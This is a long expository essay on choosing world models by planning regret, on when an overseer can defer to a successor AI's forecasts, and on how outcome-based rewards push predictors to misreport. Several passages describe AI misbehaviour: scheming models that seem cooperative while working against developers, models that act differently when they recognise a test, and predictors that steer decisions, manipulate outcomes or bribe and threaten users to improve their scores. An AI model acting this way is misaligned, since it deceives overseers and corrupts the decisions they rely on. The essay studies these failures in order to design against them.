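In tests by Lu and colleagues with a horizon of 25 steps, wrong predictions caused more bad choices than the planning cost did in every combination of model and task. An evaluator can tell which one caused a bad choice by applying the planner's cost to the real outcomes. If the resulting choice is still bad, a more accurate world model will not fix it.

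### What lower prediction error is still good for

Prediction error can at least help reject a poor model. Cheung and He (2026), in *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance*, continued training LeWorldModel and tested it after each pass through the data. On the block-pushing task, the first pass reduced one-step error by 32% and raised the success rate from 90.0% to 94.4%. Over the next four passes, the error fell by another 11% but the success rate hardly changed. Across those later versions, the correlation between error and success was almost zero.

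The zero correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the later versions differed little in error and the trials could not reliably detect differences in success below about 4 to 7 percentage points. The TwoRoom result is more striking because a 93% reduction in error changed success by −0.7 points (95% interval −4.2 to 3.1).

Other experiments find that models with nearly the same prediction error can differ in planning success. In *Rethinking Planning Recovery in Quantized Latent World Models* (2026), two kinds of disturbance produced prediction errors within about 1% of each other but success rates 5.7 points apart. *How Latent Transition Geometry Matters for Planning in World Models* (2026) adjusted models to have similar errors over five steps and still found differences in success on several tasks.

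Most of this evidence comes from small simulations, and much of it from LeWorldModel, so it does not show how often prediction error would mislead someone choosing a model for a real robot. Larger models provide some evidence too. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two benchmarks of robot video models. In one, the models ranked differently by video quality than by usefulness. In the other, video quality did not reliably predict whether a robot could carry out the actions shown.

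### A selection procedure

The developer should first write down the task, the available actions, how far ahead the planner will look and what counts as success. Yu and colleagues call this specification a *decision contract*. If a model will serve several tasks, the developer should test it on each one, because a fact that is irrelevant to one task may determine the best action in another.

All the models should score the same candidate actions from the same starting states. If each model searched for its own candidates, differences in results could come from the search as well as from the predictions. The shared set should include some random candidates and some from the end of each model's own search. The late-search candidates matter most, because a search tends to select actions whose value the model overestimates. If they all came from one model's search, the set could miss errors that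 would mislead the planner when it used another model.

The next step is to carry out every candidate and record what happens. This is easy in a simulator that can return to the same state. On a real robot it may be possible only for a few candidates on a few tasks, but those should include the ones with the best predicted results. Yu and colleagues call the difference between the predicted and real value of such a plan the *exploitability gap*. For the robot whose model predicts that route 3 will take 9 minutes when it really takes 14, the gap is 5 minutes. They surveyed roughly 40 papers that used world models for control or related purposes and found essentially none that reported this gap.

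The developer can now calculate each model's average regret, which is the real cost of the candidate it chose minus that of the best candidate in the set. The real cost should come from the task itself, such as the block's distance from its target, and not from the planner's cost function. Regret depends only on the candidate that each model chose, so it can be noisy when there are few starting states. The developer can also measure how often each model puts two candidates in the right order, which uses more of the data. For confidence intervals, the developer should resample whole starting states, not single candidates.

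The models with the lowest regret should go on to closed-loop trials, in which each choice affects the states that follow. These trials test the planner as well as the model. *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* (2026) divides the failure rate into a part that no planner could avoid with the given model, cost function and computing budget, and a part due to the search. Trying a second planner on each model can show whether a model failed only because the search was poor.

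The trials need to be numerous and matched. With 50 trials and a success rate near 90%, the standard error is about 4 percentage points, which is larger than many of the improvements in these studies. Cheung and He found that one model's success rate on a cube-moving task ranged from 58% to 84% when only the random seed of the evaluation changed. The developer should therefore test the models on the same starting states, with the same seeds and computing time, and train each type of model more than once. If the closed-loop trials then clearly contradict the regret figures, the developer should go by the trials, because they include the states that a model's own earlier mistakes lead to.

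## Deciding whether to rely on a successor model's judgement

A robot's developer can compare world models by running their plans in a simulator. A company replacing the AI model that advises it on real decisions has a harder choice, because it must decide whether to rely on the new model before knowing what the model will forecast. The overseer who makes this choice may be a person or, in some proposals, the current AI model. Philosophers have studied the more general question of when to let someone else's probabilities guide a decision before seeing them.

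### The value of free information

In the easier case, the overseer hears the forecast and then makes her own decision. This case falls under a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967, which shows that someone who maximizes expected payoff never expects to lose by looking at free information before choosing. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds earlier versions of the argument in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson and a 1954 book by Leonard Savage.

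Hosiasson's paper has an example of a photographer who must decide whether to travel on Sunday to a country town where he can work only in fine weather. Suppose the trip earns him 100 if it is fine and costs him 50 if it rains, and the chance of fine weather is 30%. Going is worth 0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 50 = −5 on average, so he should stay at home and earn nothing. Now suppose he can look at a barometer first. It reads high on 40% of days, when the chance of fine weather is 60%, and low on the rest, when the chance is 10%. Going is worth 40 on average after a high reading and −35 after a low one. If he looks first and goes only after a high reading, he expects to earn 0.4 × 40 = 16.

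The proof generalizes this calculation. Without looking, the photographer has to take the same action after every reading. If he looks, he can take the best action for each reading, and he is still free to do the same thing every time. Therefore

sum over readings of the best action's value ≥ best action's sum of values over readings,

where each value is weighted by the probability of the reading. The two sides are equal only if one action is best after every reading. The theorem assumes that looking costs nothing and that he updates his beliefs by the rules of probability.

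The photographer interprets the barometer himself, so he could still use it if he knew that a high reading on this instrument meant rain. An overseer who lets a successor model's probabilities settle the decision gives up the chance to reinterpret them, so she needs a further reason to expect a good result.

### Reflection and experts who doubt themselves

She would have such a reason if, on hearing the successor's probabilities, she would adopt them as her own anyway. This principle is called *reflection*. If π stands for the overseer's present probabilities and ρ for any set of probabilities the expert might turn out to have, it requires that for every event

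π(event, given that the expert's probabilities are ρ) = ρ(event).

Under reflection, handing over the decision has the same result as hearing the expert and then choosing, so Good's theorem covers both.

*Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) explains why reflection is too strict. Reflection rules out relying on any expert who is unsure of being the expert, even though the best-informed person may well have such doubts. Suppose an overseer has two advisers, Ann and Bea, and wants to follow the expert, meaning whichever of them is better informed. She gives each a 50% chance of being the expert. Ann is 90% sure that she is the expert if she is, and Bea is 80% sure if she is. On the assumption that the expert's probabilities are Ann's, the overseer is certain that Ann is the expert. But reflection requires her to adopt Ann's probabilities on that assumption, so she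 would also have to be only 90% sure that Ann is the expert, which is a contradiction.

The overseer would still gain by letting the expert bet for her on which adviser the expert is. Whichever adviser that is, the expert backs the right answer, so the overseer wins 1 on an even bet with a stake of 1. If the overseer picks an answer herself, she breaks even on average.

Several philosophers have proposed a weaker principle, *new reflection*, under which the overseer adopts the probabilities the expert would have after learning that she is the expert. Ann would then be certain too, which removes the contradiction. But new reflection also permits reliance on terrible advisers. Suppose that whichever adviser is the expert gives herself only a 20% chance of being the expert. She would become certain if she learned that she was, so new reflection still holds. Until then she backs the wrong answer,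 and an overseer who lets her bet always loses.

### Total trust

In Dorst and colleagues' decision-based theory, an overseer defers to an expert if, for every decision problem, she expects to do at least as well by using the expert's probabilities to choose as by picking any option herself. She still evaluates the options by her own payoffs.

They prove that this preference is equivalent to a condition called *total trust*. For every quantity X and every number t,

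overseer's expectation of X, given that the expert's estimate of X is at least t, ≥ t.

X can be any quantity that depends on how the world turns out, such as inches of rain or the profit from an action. If the overseer learns that the expert's estimate is high, the overseer's own estimate must also be high, but the two need not match. The overseer totally trusts the expert in the case where Ann would be 90% sure and Bea 80%, but not in the case where the expert gives herself 20%.

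One half of the equivalence, that relying on the expert for every decision requires total trust, is easy to show. Suppose total trust fails because the overseer expects a project to make a profit of only 8 when the expert's estimate is 10 or more. The expert then has to choose between the project and a sure payment just under 10. She picks the project when her estimate is 10 or more, and the overseer then expects 8 instead of almost 10. Otherwise the expert picks the sure payment. The overseer would therefore do better to take the sure payment every time. The other half, that total trust is enough for every decision, has a longer proof, which Dorst and colleagues give for a finite number of possible states of the world.

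An overseer can trust an expert about the probability of every event and still expect to lose by letting the expert decide for her. In an example that Dorst and colleagues found by computer, the overseer gives three possible states probabilities of 17%, 56% and 27%. A gamble pays 29 in the first state and loses 3 in the second and 13 in the third. The expert might have any of three sets of probabilities, and the gamble's expected payoff is positive under each of them (6.9, 0.3 or 0.6), so the expert always accepts it. The overseer trusts this expert about every event, even on the assumption that some other event has happened, but by her own probabilities the gamble loses 0.26 on average. A successor that does well on yes-or-no forecasts could therefore be a poor guide to decisions whose payoffs depend on several outcomes.

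### Trust about one question

Few experts deserve trust about everything. *Local Trust*, an essay based on the work of Dorst and colleagues, gives the example of the US National Weather Service, whose forecasts are worth using for rain but would be worth ignoring for the price of Nvidia shares in ten years. For a single yes-or-no event, the local version of total trust has two parts, which must hold for every t:

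π(event, given that the expert's forecast is at least t) ≥ t

π(event, given that the expert's forecast is at most t) ≤ t

These conditions are enough for the overseer to delegate any decision about the event. Suppose her own probability is below her threshold for acting, so she would not act without the forecast. The expert's forecast changes her action only if it reaches the threshold, and the event is then likely enough to make acting worthwhile. If her own probability is above the threshold, the same argument applies to forecasts low enough to stop her from acting. For questions with more than two answers, Dorst and colleagues conjectured but did not prove that local trust is enough.

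Because every proper score is an average over thresholds, an overseer who locally trusts an expert about an event expects the expert's forecast to score at least as well as her own under every proper scoring rule. Levinstein proved in 2019 that, conversely, an overseer who expects this under every continuous, strictly proper scoring rule trusts the expert about that event. Expecting the expert to score better under a single rule, such as the Brier score, is not enough to establish trust.

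### An overconfident forecaster who deserves trust

*Local Trust* describes a forecaster, Alice, who is sure of her own forecasts but slightly overconfident. The overseer's beliefs about her, expressed as a typical 60 days, are:

| Alice's forecast of rain | Days | Wet days | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| 75% | 20 | 14 | 70% |
| 25% | 24 | 6 | 25% |
| 0% | 12 | 0 | 0% |

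It rains on 40% of all days. The overseer does not reflect Alice's forecasts, because on hearing 75% the overseer would believe 70%. But the overseer does trust them. For example, when Alice gives 75% or more, it rains on 18 days out of 24, which is exactly 75%.

Suppose an unprotected wet day costs 100. The table shows the total cost over 60 days for different daily costs of protection:

| Daily cost of protection | 10 | 30 | 50 | 72 | 75 | 90 |
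|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer assumes 40% every day | 600 | 1,800 | 2,400 | 2,400 | 2,400 | 2,400 |
| Overseer takes Alice's forecasts at face value | 480 | 1,320 | 1,800 | 2,328 | 2,400 | 2,360 |
| Overseer hears Alice and uses her own estimate | 480 | 1,320 | 1,800 | 2,288 | 2,300 | 2,360 |

Relying on Alice is never worse than relying on the base rate, whatever protection costs. Her overconfidence matters only if protection costs between 70 and 75. If it costs 72, the average daily cost is 40.0 with the base rate, 38.8 with Alice's raw forecasts and 38.1 with the overseer's corrected ones.

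The result matters for AI because, according to *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), current models are prone to overconfidence even when they are wrong. Overconfidence alone is not a reason to reject a successor, but Alice only just passes. If it rained on 13 of her 75% days instead of 14, an overseer with a protection cost of 72 would pay 2,328 by following her and 2,300 by never protecting. Alice would still have a much better Brier score, 0.154 against 0.236.

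An expert can also be trustworthy but too timid to be much use. In an example from the discussion of *Local Trust*, the overseer thinks rain has a 50% chance, and the expert says 60% when rain is certain and 40% when it is impossible. If protection costs 72, the expert's forecasts never justify it, so following them costs an average of 50 a day, the same as ignoring them. An overseer who corrects the forecasts protects only on wet days and pays an average of 36 a day.

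By Good's theorem, hearing a forecast and then deciding is always at least as good as delegating the decision, if hearing the forecast is free. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) similarly argues that users should weigh an AI's view with their other evidence and not simply adopt it, and that this gives people a reason based on knowledge, as well as a moral one, to oversee AI. The argument is strongest when the overseer has information the model lacks, such as the model's record of overconfidence. Delegation makes more sense when a model makes thousands of decisions a day, or when checking a forecast would take longer than the decision allows.

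### A test for successor models

An overseer considering a successor model should first list the decisions she would delegate and the threshold for each. The successor needs to be trustworthy only at those thresholds. For example, someone whose cost of protection is never between 70 and 75 can ignore Alice's overconfidence.

She should then put separate prices on false reassurance, where the model leads her to leave a real problem alone, and false alarms. Suppose a company uses an AI model to decide which software changes need a security review. A needless review costs 1, and releasing a flawed change costs 20 more than reviewing it would have. The company runs its present model and the successor on the same 10,000 past changes to its website and the same 10,000 to its payment system:

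| | Flaws missed | Needless reviews | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website, present model | 150 | 1,150 | 4,150 |
| Website, successor | 120 | 520 | 2,920 |
| Payments, present model | 100 | 1,100 | 3,100 |
| Payments, successor | 180 | 280 | 3,880 |

In these invented figures, the successor makes far fewer errors in both areas and has a lower total cost, 6,800 compared with 7,250 for the present model. But on payments it misses 80 more flaws, which cost more than it saves by needing fewer reviews. The total cost would be lowest, at 6,020, if the company used the successor for the website and kept the present model for payments. Even if no flaw escaped both models, the standard error of each cost difference would be about 330 to 340, so neither difference is likely to be due to chance.

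Miscalibration might explain the payments result. If the successor assigns a 3% chance of a flaw to changes of which 8% are flawed, recalibration could fix the problem, because the threshold for a review, 1/21 or about 5%, lies between the two figures.

Comparing the successor with the present model is a stricter test than comparing it with the base rate, because the overseer starts each case with the present model's forecast, which already separates some cases from others. The overseer should delegate every decision only if the successor satisfies the two trust conditions within each group of cases to which the present model gives the same forecast. For example, the steady and patchy forecasters, whom Blackwell's order could not rank, were both calibrated, so someone who knows only the base rate should trust either. But on days when the steady forecaster gave 20% and the patchy one gave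 50% or more, it rained only one time in four, so someone who already had the steady forecasts should not hand every decision to the patchy forecaster.

Finally, the overseer should limit her reliance to the kinds of case she has tested. *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026), from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, discusses a much larger handover, in which AI models do nearly all the work of developing and aligning their successors. Redwood expects that developers will probably hand over some tasks well before they hand over everything. If models were good enough at everything except strategy, for example, people could keep making the strategic choices until later models improved. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024), a framework for arguing that an AI system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, includes deference to credible AI advisers as one possible kind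 of argument for when AI becomes much more powerful.

### Errors in the overseer's own estimates

Total trust describes what the overseer believes about the expert, so an overseer who is wrong about Alice's record can meet every formal condition and still lose money by relying on Alice. Past cases help to correct such mistakes, but detecting small differences takes a lot of data. Alice's 75% forecasts deserve trust if they come true 70% of the time, but not if they come true 65% of the time. The overseer would need about 340 of these forecasts before the gap between those two frequencies was twice the standard error.

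Many of the tasks Redwood has in mind, such as research on poorly understood questions, may have no record of right answers. People would have to grade the work, and their judgment may be poor. If developers train or select models by those grades, they may get a model that imitates human judgment, including its errors.

Redwood suggests several ways to reduce this problem. Developers could leave forecasting out of a model's training, then give it large resources and ask it to forecast as well as it can. Events would later show whether the forecasts were right, and good forecasting takes some of the same strategic ability as work that nobody can check. Developers could also remove the known results of a well-understood field, such as string theory, from a model's training data and have it repeat the research. Finally, they could vary the quality of human oversight during training. If the model's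 behavior gets much worse with weaker oversight, its good results probably depend on people being able to check its work and may not carry over to work they cannot check. Redwood expects such tests to give useful signals but not high assurance.

### Decisions unlike those in the test

A successor may also face decisions that were not in the record. The main difficulty may be the kind of work rather than its length. Redwood thinks a test could last a fifth as long as the planned period of use, but developers cannot safely let the successor build a more powerful AI just to see whether it makes good choices along the way.

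A more capable model can also change which decisions arise. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent's *reach* as the range of problems it can take on. In one example, a person and an agent have the same beliefs and values, and each opens a box only if its average payoff is zero or more. The person has access to three boxes and earns 0.67 per box on average. The agent has access to the same three and two better ones, and earns 1.90. If the two extra boxes had been dangerous in a way neither the person nor the agent understood, the agent's greater reach would have been a disadvantage, and comparing their results on the three shared boxes would not have revealed it.

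The overseer could instead learn by trial and error whether to delegate. Herrmann and colleagues simulated this approach with a standard learning method, which settled on the better choice between delegating and acting alone. They point out that trial and error becomes less suitable as the stakes rise. It would suit the website changes much better than a decision the company makes only once, because each mistake on the website does little harm and the company soon has many results.

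### Good forecasts and different aims

Accurate probabilities do not show that a model's goals match the overseer's. The results of Dorst and colleagues avoid this issue because they always combine the expert's probabilities with the overseer's payoffs, whereas an agent that makes the choice itself uses its own payoffs.

Herrmann and colleagues prove that delegating every decision to such an agent requires near-perfect agreement on values. Whenever the overseer would prefer one action to another after learning exactly what the agent believes and values, the agent must prefer it too. The theorem assumes a rich range of possible actions and an agent that is certain of its own beliefs and values and maximizes expected payoff. Neural networks often do not behave this way, but Herrmann and colleagues argue that opaque systems would only make the problem harder.

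For a limited set of decisions, useful information can outweigh different values. In another of their examples, a box contains −$400, $25, $100 or $225 with equal probability. A player who cares about her average winnings leaves it closed, because it is worth −$12.50 on average. An adviser learns one amount that is not in the box and decides whether to open it, but he values every gain or loss by its square root, so large losses worry him less than they worry her. Letting him decide earns her about $23 on average. An adviser with the same information and her own values would earn her $29, so the difference in values costs her about $6. (Herrmann and colleagues add a $50 fee and still recommend delegation, but the score they give for the adviser matches the case without a fee. With the fee, she would lose money.)

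Letting an adviser decide can also leave the player worse off. A second box contains −5, 3 or 8, and she earns 2 on average by always opening it. If she let an adviser with similar extra information and her own values decide, her average would rise to 2.33. But if he values opening the box either 4 more or 3 less than she does, with equal probability, her average falls to 1.92, so she should decide for herself.

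Behavioral tests may not reveal such differences in a capable AI model. Redwood's proposals assume that developers have separately ruled out *scheming*, in which a model secretly works against them while appearing cooperative. They also assume that the model does not behave differently because it recognizes a test. Without those assumptions, a model could do well on the tests while waiting for an untested situation.

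An overseer can depend less on the successor's aims by asking it only for probabilities and applying her own thresholds. She then does not need the agreement on values that Herrmann and colleagues require, provided the successor reports its probabilities honestly. A model that cares which action she takes may have a reason to misreport them.

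## What happens when predictors are rewarded for outcomes

An overseer can calculate what a predictor's forecasts are worth without giving the predictor any reason to change them. The calculation becomes a reward once someone's pay depends on it or a developer trains a model on it. Selection can also act as a reward, as Hudson (2024) notes in *Joint Scoring Rules*. If developers keep the models that score best in live use, they favor any model whose forecasts happen to influence events in ways that improve its score.

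Rewarding predictors for outcomes carries little risk when the action cannot change the event, as when a grower protects a crop from frost. She can pay an adviser according to what his recommendation would have saved her, whether or not she followed it. The adviser then does best by recommending the action with the highest expected payoff. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) describes such a score. Rewarding predictors is harder when the outcome depends on the action, because the user sees the result of only one action and the forecasts help decide which action that is.

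### An adviser paid for accuracy

Suppose a company will launch either a phone or a watch. Its adviser knows that the phone has a 50% chance of making a profit and the watch has a 25% chance. The company launches the product with the higher forecast and pays the adviser according to the Brier score of that forecast alone. The probabilities come from a 2010 example by Othman and Sandholm.

| Forecast for the phone | Forecast for the watch | Product launched | Chance of profit | Expected Brier score (lower is better) |
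|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (honest) | 25% (honest) | Phone | 50% | 0.250 |
| 20% (false) | 25% (honest) | Watch | 25% | 0.188 |

The adviser earns more by lying about the phone, and the lie halves the company's chance of a profit. Nobody discovers the lie, because the phone never goes on sale. After many such decisions, the adviser's record would contain only calibrated forecasts, with a better Brier score than an honest adviser's.

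An honest forecast p has an expected Brier score of p(1 − p), the uncertainty term in Murphy's decomposition. A forecaster usually can't change that term, but this adviser influences which event he predicts, so he prefers the product whose chance of profit is furthest from 50%, even if that product is certain to fail. Othman and Sandholm proved that no score that treats the outcomes symmetrically can avoid this problem if the company always takes the action with the most favorable forecast.

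*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes another motive for lying. In a *decision market*, traders forecast the result of each possible action. The organizer pays them for improving on the previous forecast and cancels all payments for actions not taken. Suppose a company will invest in either solar or wind power, whichever the market thinks is more likely to make a profit. The market gives solar a 2/3 chance and wind 2/5. The last trader agrees about wind but believes solar's chance is only 1/3. If she corrects only the solar forecast, the company invests in wind and she earns nothing. If she also claims that wind has no chance of profit, the company invests in solar, and she expects to earn 2/9 under a version of the Brier score.

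### Taking every action with some probability

One remedy is for the company to occasionally launch the less promising product. Chen and colleagues prove that a market can strictly reward honesty about every action only if every action has some chance of being chosen, whatever the forecasts are. If an action will never be chosen, two people who disagree only about that action expect the same pay from any given report, so no payment rule can make both of them prefer to report honestly. There are exceptions with a single expert, but Chen and colleagues think they are too narrow to be useful.

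Any positive launch probabilities are enough if the company divides each score by the probability of the action it took. Suppose it launches the product with the higher forecast 95% of the time. When it launches the other one, it multiplies the adviser's Brier score by 20. His expected score is then the sum of the expected Brier scores for both products, whichever one he gives the higher forecast. An honest adviser expects 0.25 + 0.1875 = 0.4375. If he gives the phone 20%, he expects 0.34 + 0.1875 = 0.5275, which is worse.

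To get honest forecasts, the company launches the worse product one time in 20, which lowers its chance of profit from 50% to 48.75%. It could launch the worse product less often, but if an action has a one-in-a-million chance of being chosen, its score must be multiplied by a million. Few people could credibly promise to take a catastrophic action at random. Hudson adds that people may not know the exact probabilities of their choices, and that training an AI model this way takes more and more data as the probabilities shrink.

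### Paying the adviser in shares

A company that only needs to know what to do can avoid random choices by giving the adviser a share of the profit and following his recommendation. He then earns the most when he recommends the option he expects to be most profitable for the company. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove in *Decision Scoring Rules* that, apart from some edge cases, every payment rule that makes the best recommendation optimal for a single adviser amounts to giving or selling him shares in the decision maker's payoff.

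Selling the shares at a range of prices also reveals how good he thinks the action is. Suppose one share pays 1 if the launched product makes a profit, and the company sells it in thin slices at a price per share that rises steadily from 0 to 1. After recommending the phone, the adviser buys until the price reaches 0.5, which reveals his estimate. He pays 0.125 for half a share worth 0.25. If he recommended the watch, he would buy only a quarter of a share and expect to gain 0.031 instead of 0.125. In general, an adviser who estimates the chance of profit at r receives

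ry − r²/2,

where y is 1 if the product makes a profit and 0 if it does not.

Oesterheld and Conitzer also prove that such rules can strictly reward honesty only about the recommended action's expected payoff. If only two payoffs are possible, such as a fixed profit and a fixed loss, the expected payoff determines the whole forecast. Suppose instead that one plan always pays 50, while another pays 0 or 100 with equal probability. The adviser must expect the same reward for recommending and honestly describing either, since otherwise he would sometimes recommend a slightly worse plan of the type that earned him more. A third plan, which follows one of these two at random with equal probability, also has an expected payoff of 50 and must bring the same reward. The expected reward for describing this mixture correctly is the average of what the same description would earn under the first two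 plans. Neither of those amounts can exceed the reward for honesty, so both must equal it. An adviser who recommends the safe plan therefore loses nothing by describing it as the mixture.

The company can learn more if it knows that the expected payoffs of any two actions differ by more than some margin. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) shows that the company can then add a strictly proper score to the adviser's share, scaled so that it can never outweigh the margin. In the launch example, the expected payoffs differ by 0.25. If the adviser gets 1 for a profit plus 0.2 × (1 − Brier score), he expects 0.65 with the phone and at most 0.41 with the watch. The added score also gives him a reason to forecast the phone's chances accurately.

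Shares also expose the adviser to risk, and *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) points out that the classic theory of proper scores assumes people are risk-neutral. An adviser who values money by its square root would recommend a guaranteed 40 over an even chance of 0 or 100, even though the gamble averages 50. Oesterheld and Conitzer warn against letting any of several advisers sell shares short, because a short seller would profit if the project failed.

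### Advisers with interests of their own

Many advisers have a stake in the decision before anyone pays them. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2012) gives the example of an executive who asks a division head how likely it is that demand for a new product will be strong. The division head will gain influence if the company develops it. Unlike the launch example, this one assumes that the decision doesn't affect the event she forecasts.

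Suppose the executive approves development if the forecast is 60% or more and pays the predictor 100,000 × (1 − Brier score), and approval is worth 20,000 to her. If she believes the probability is 20%, reporting 60% costs her 16,000 in expected pay but gains her 20,000. Boutilier proposes subtracting her private benefit from her pay whenever the executive makes the decision she wants. She then gains nothing from approval itself, so only the proper score affects her incentives.

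The executive needs to know how much the predictor values approval. If he underestimates this by 1,000, she will exaggerate by up to 10 percentage points to reach the 60% threshold, because the penalty for a 10-point error is exactly 1,000. This does limited harm, because near the threshold the executive is almost indifferent between approving and refusing. Boutilier suggests making the score penalize errors most heavily around the thresholds where a wrong decision would do the most harm, much as a weighted score does.

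The expert may also refuse to give a forecast if she expects the executive to approve the product without one. To ensure she takes part, the company may have to pay her as much as the difference between her best and worst possible results. Boutilier therefore recommends choosing experts who have little stake in the decision or whose interests are close to the company's.

### Two predictors in competition

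Hudson's remedy uses two predictors. Each receives its own score for the action taken, minus the other's score. If both know the true probabilities, neither gains from steering the company to the watch, because the easier forecast improves both scores equally.

When the predictors disagree, the company in Hudson's main version believes the more optimistic forecast for each action. If one predictor gives the phone 20% and the other gives it the true 50%, the company launches the phone, and the false forecast has an average squared error of 0.34, compared with 0.25 for the true one. If both give it 20%, either can gain 0.09 on average by switching to the true 50%. If one falsely gives the watch 80%, the company launches the watch, and the honest predictor wins by 0.30 on average.

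Hudson proves that when neither predictor can gain by changing only its own forecasts, the company takes its best action and gets an accurate forecast of the full range of results from that action. No other symmetric type of score achieves this. The company only has to choose the forecast it likes best, without putting a number on its payoffs.

In a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, Hudson deliberately let models learn from their influence on the choice of action. Models trained with an ordinary score became very accurate about the action taken. Their accuracy about actions in general improved early on but then fell, and the user's payoff soon stopped rising. With zero-sum scores, overall accuracy improved and the payoff kept rising. Zero-sum training also reduced steering in models that had already learned to steer the choice of action.

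The proofs assume that both predictors have the same information. Suppose one predictor knows nothing and gives every product 50%. Its Brier score is always 0.25, so subtracting it from the informed predictor's score doesn't discourage steering. Suppose the company also averages the forecasts, a rule that works when the predictors are equally informed. The informed predictor can give the phone 20% and the watch 25%. The averages are then 35% and 37.5%, so the company launches the watch and the informed predictor gains 0.06 by lying.

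Hudson's post on the project, *Safe Predictive Agents with Joint Scoring Rules*, suggests using two copies of one model. This works only if each copy treats the other's forecast as fixed, even though both reason the same way. Hudson doubts that any version of the method can guarantee honesty when predictors have private information.

Vague descriptions of the actions also let predictors steer the decision. If a professor asks only which restaurant to choose, the forecasts can still influence what he orders. Hudson suggests narrowing the choice in stages, from the type of food to the restaurant to the dish, which needs few comparisons even when there are many possible meals.

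### Forecasts that bring about what they predict

A public forecast can change an event even if nobody is choosing between listed actions. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers withdraw their money if a run seems likely. In the example, a forecast p makes the true probability

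f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

A forecast is *self-consistent* if it equals the probability that results from publishing it. Here there are three, at 10%, 60% and 90%. The expected Brier scores follow from the formula:

| Published forecast of a run | 0% | 10% | 60% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resulting probability | 8.1% | 10% | 60% | 90% | 94.6% |
| Expected Brier score (lower is better) | 0.081 | 0.090 | 0.240 | 0.090 | 0.054 |

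The AI gets its best possible score by announcing that a bank run is certain. That forecast is slightly inaccurate and almost ruins the bank, although a forecast of 10% would have been exactly right.

A short calculation shows why the best-scoring forecast is rarely self-consistent. The expected Brier score is p² − 2pf + f. Setting its slope to zero gives

p − f = f′ × (p − 1/2),

where f′ is how much the true probability moves per unit change in the forecast. If forecasts have any influence, p and f can be equal at such a point only at 50%. Elsewhere, if a higher forecast makes the event more likely, the forecaster gains by exaggerating away from 50%. For example, if the self-consistent forecast is 30% and f′ is 0.2, the best-scoring forecast is 23%, and the event then has a probability of 29%.

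Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this problem affects every strictly proper score. For yes-or-no events, some scores can keep the error as small as desired if the forecast's influence has a known limit. But those scores might have to pay millions of dollars for accuracy when the probability is near two thirds and a few cents when it is near one half. With three or more outcomes, no proper score can make the error arbitrarily small. In 948 simulated cases with five outcomes, the straight-line distance between the best-scoring forecast and the resulting probabilities averaged 0.10.

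Developers can avoid the incentive by treating past outcomes as fixed during training. If they repeatedly retrain the newspaper's AI to match the frequencies that followed its last forecast, it settles on a self-consistent forecast. In the bank example, a model that starts at 50% moves to 10%, and one that starts at 70% moves to 90%. The forecasts become honest, but what happens to the bank depends on the model's initial forecast.

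Boeken and colleagues propose removing the uncertainty term from the score. After several similar cases, the evaluator estimates the squared gap between forecast and true frequency, and rewards the predictor only for keeping that gap small. Every self-consistent forecast then earns the same reward, so the predictor has no reason to encourage or prevent a bank run. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) combines a simple class of scores with audits to discourage manipulation.

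Sometimes no self-consistent forecast exists. Suppose a large Covid outbreak is certain without social distancing and impossible with it, and officials impose distancing only when the forecast chance of an outbreak is above 50%. Any forecast above 50% is then wrong because distancing prevents the outbreak, and any other forecast is wrong because the outbreak happens. Boeken and colleagues point out that making a separate forecast for each policy solves this problem, since the forecaster can correctly predict an outbreak without distancing and none with it. But if officials use those forecasts to choose a policy, the forecaster can gain by steering their choice, as the company's adviser did.

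### A stake in accuracy or in results

A predictor that is scored for accuracy and can also act can raise its score by making its forecasts come true. In the discussion of *Safe Predictive Agents with Joint Scoring Rules*, a reader imagined a predictor that bribes the leading presidential candidate to drop out and then bets on the rival. Zero-sum scoring does not prevent this, because only the briber knows what will happen. Hudson replied that a predictive model can only predict by default. That default offers no protection if the model's developers also let it act.

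Giving the predictor a share of the user's payoff gives it a reason to raise that payoff, or at least the recorded payoff. Hudson objects that if the user reports afterwards how satisfied she is, a capable AI could gain by bribing or threatening her. If she could instead define everything she values in advance, she would already have solved much of the problem of getting AI to do what people want.

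Outcome rewards encourage useful recommendations, but they also give the predictor a stake in what happens. Accuracy rewards don't reliably encourage usefulness, because a predictor can score well at thresholds that nobody uses. If neither the forecast nor the action can affect the event, a proper score weighted toward the user's thresholds largely avoids both problems.

If the action does affect the event, the company can divide the work between two advisers. One recommends a product and receives a share of the profit. The other forecasts how the recommended product will do and is paid by a proper scoring rule. Neither gains by lying, even if they have different information. This works only if the second adviser's forecast can't overrule the recommendation. Otherwise he too could gain by steering the company toward the more predictable product.
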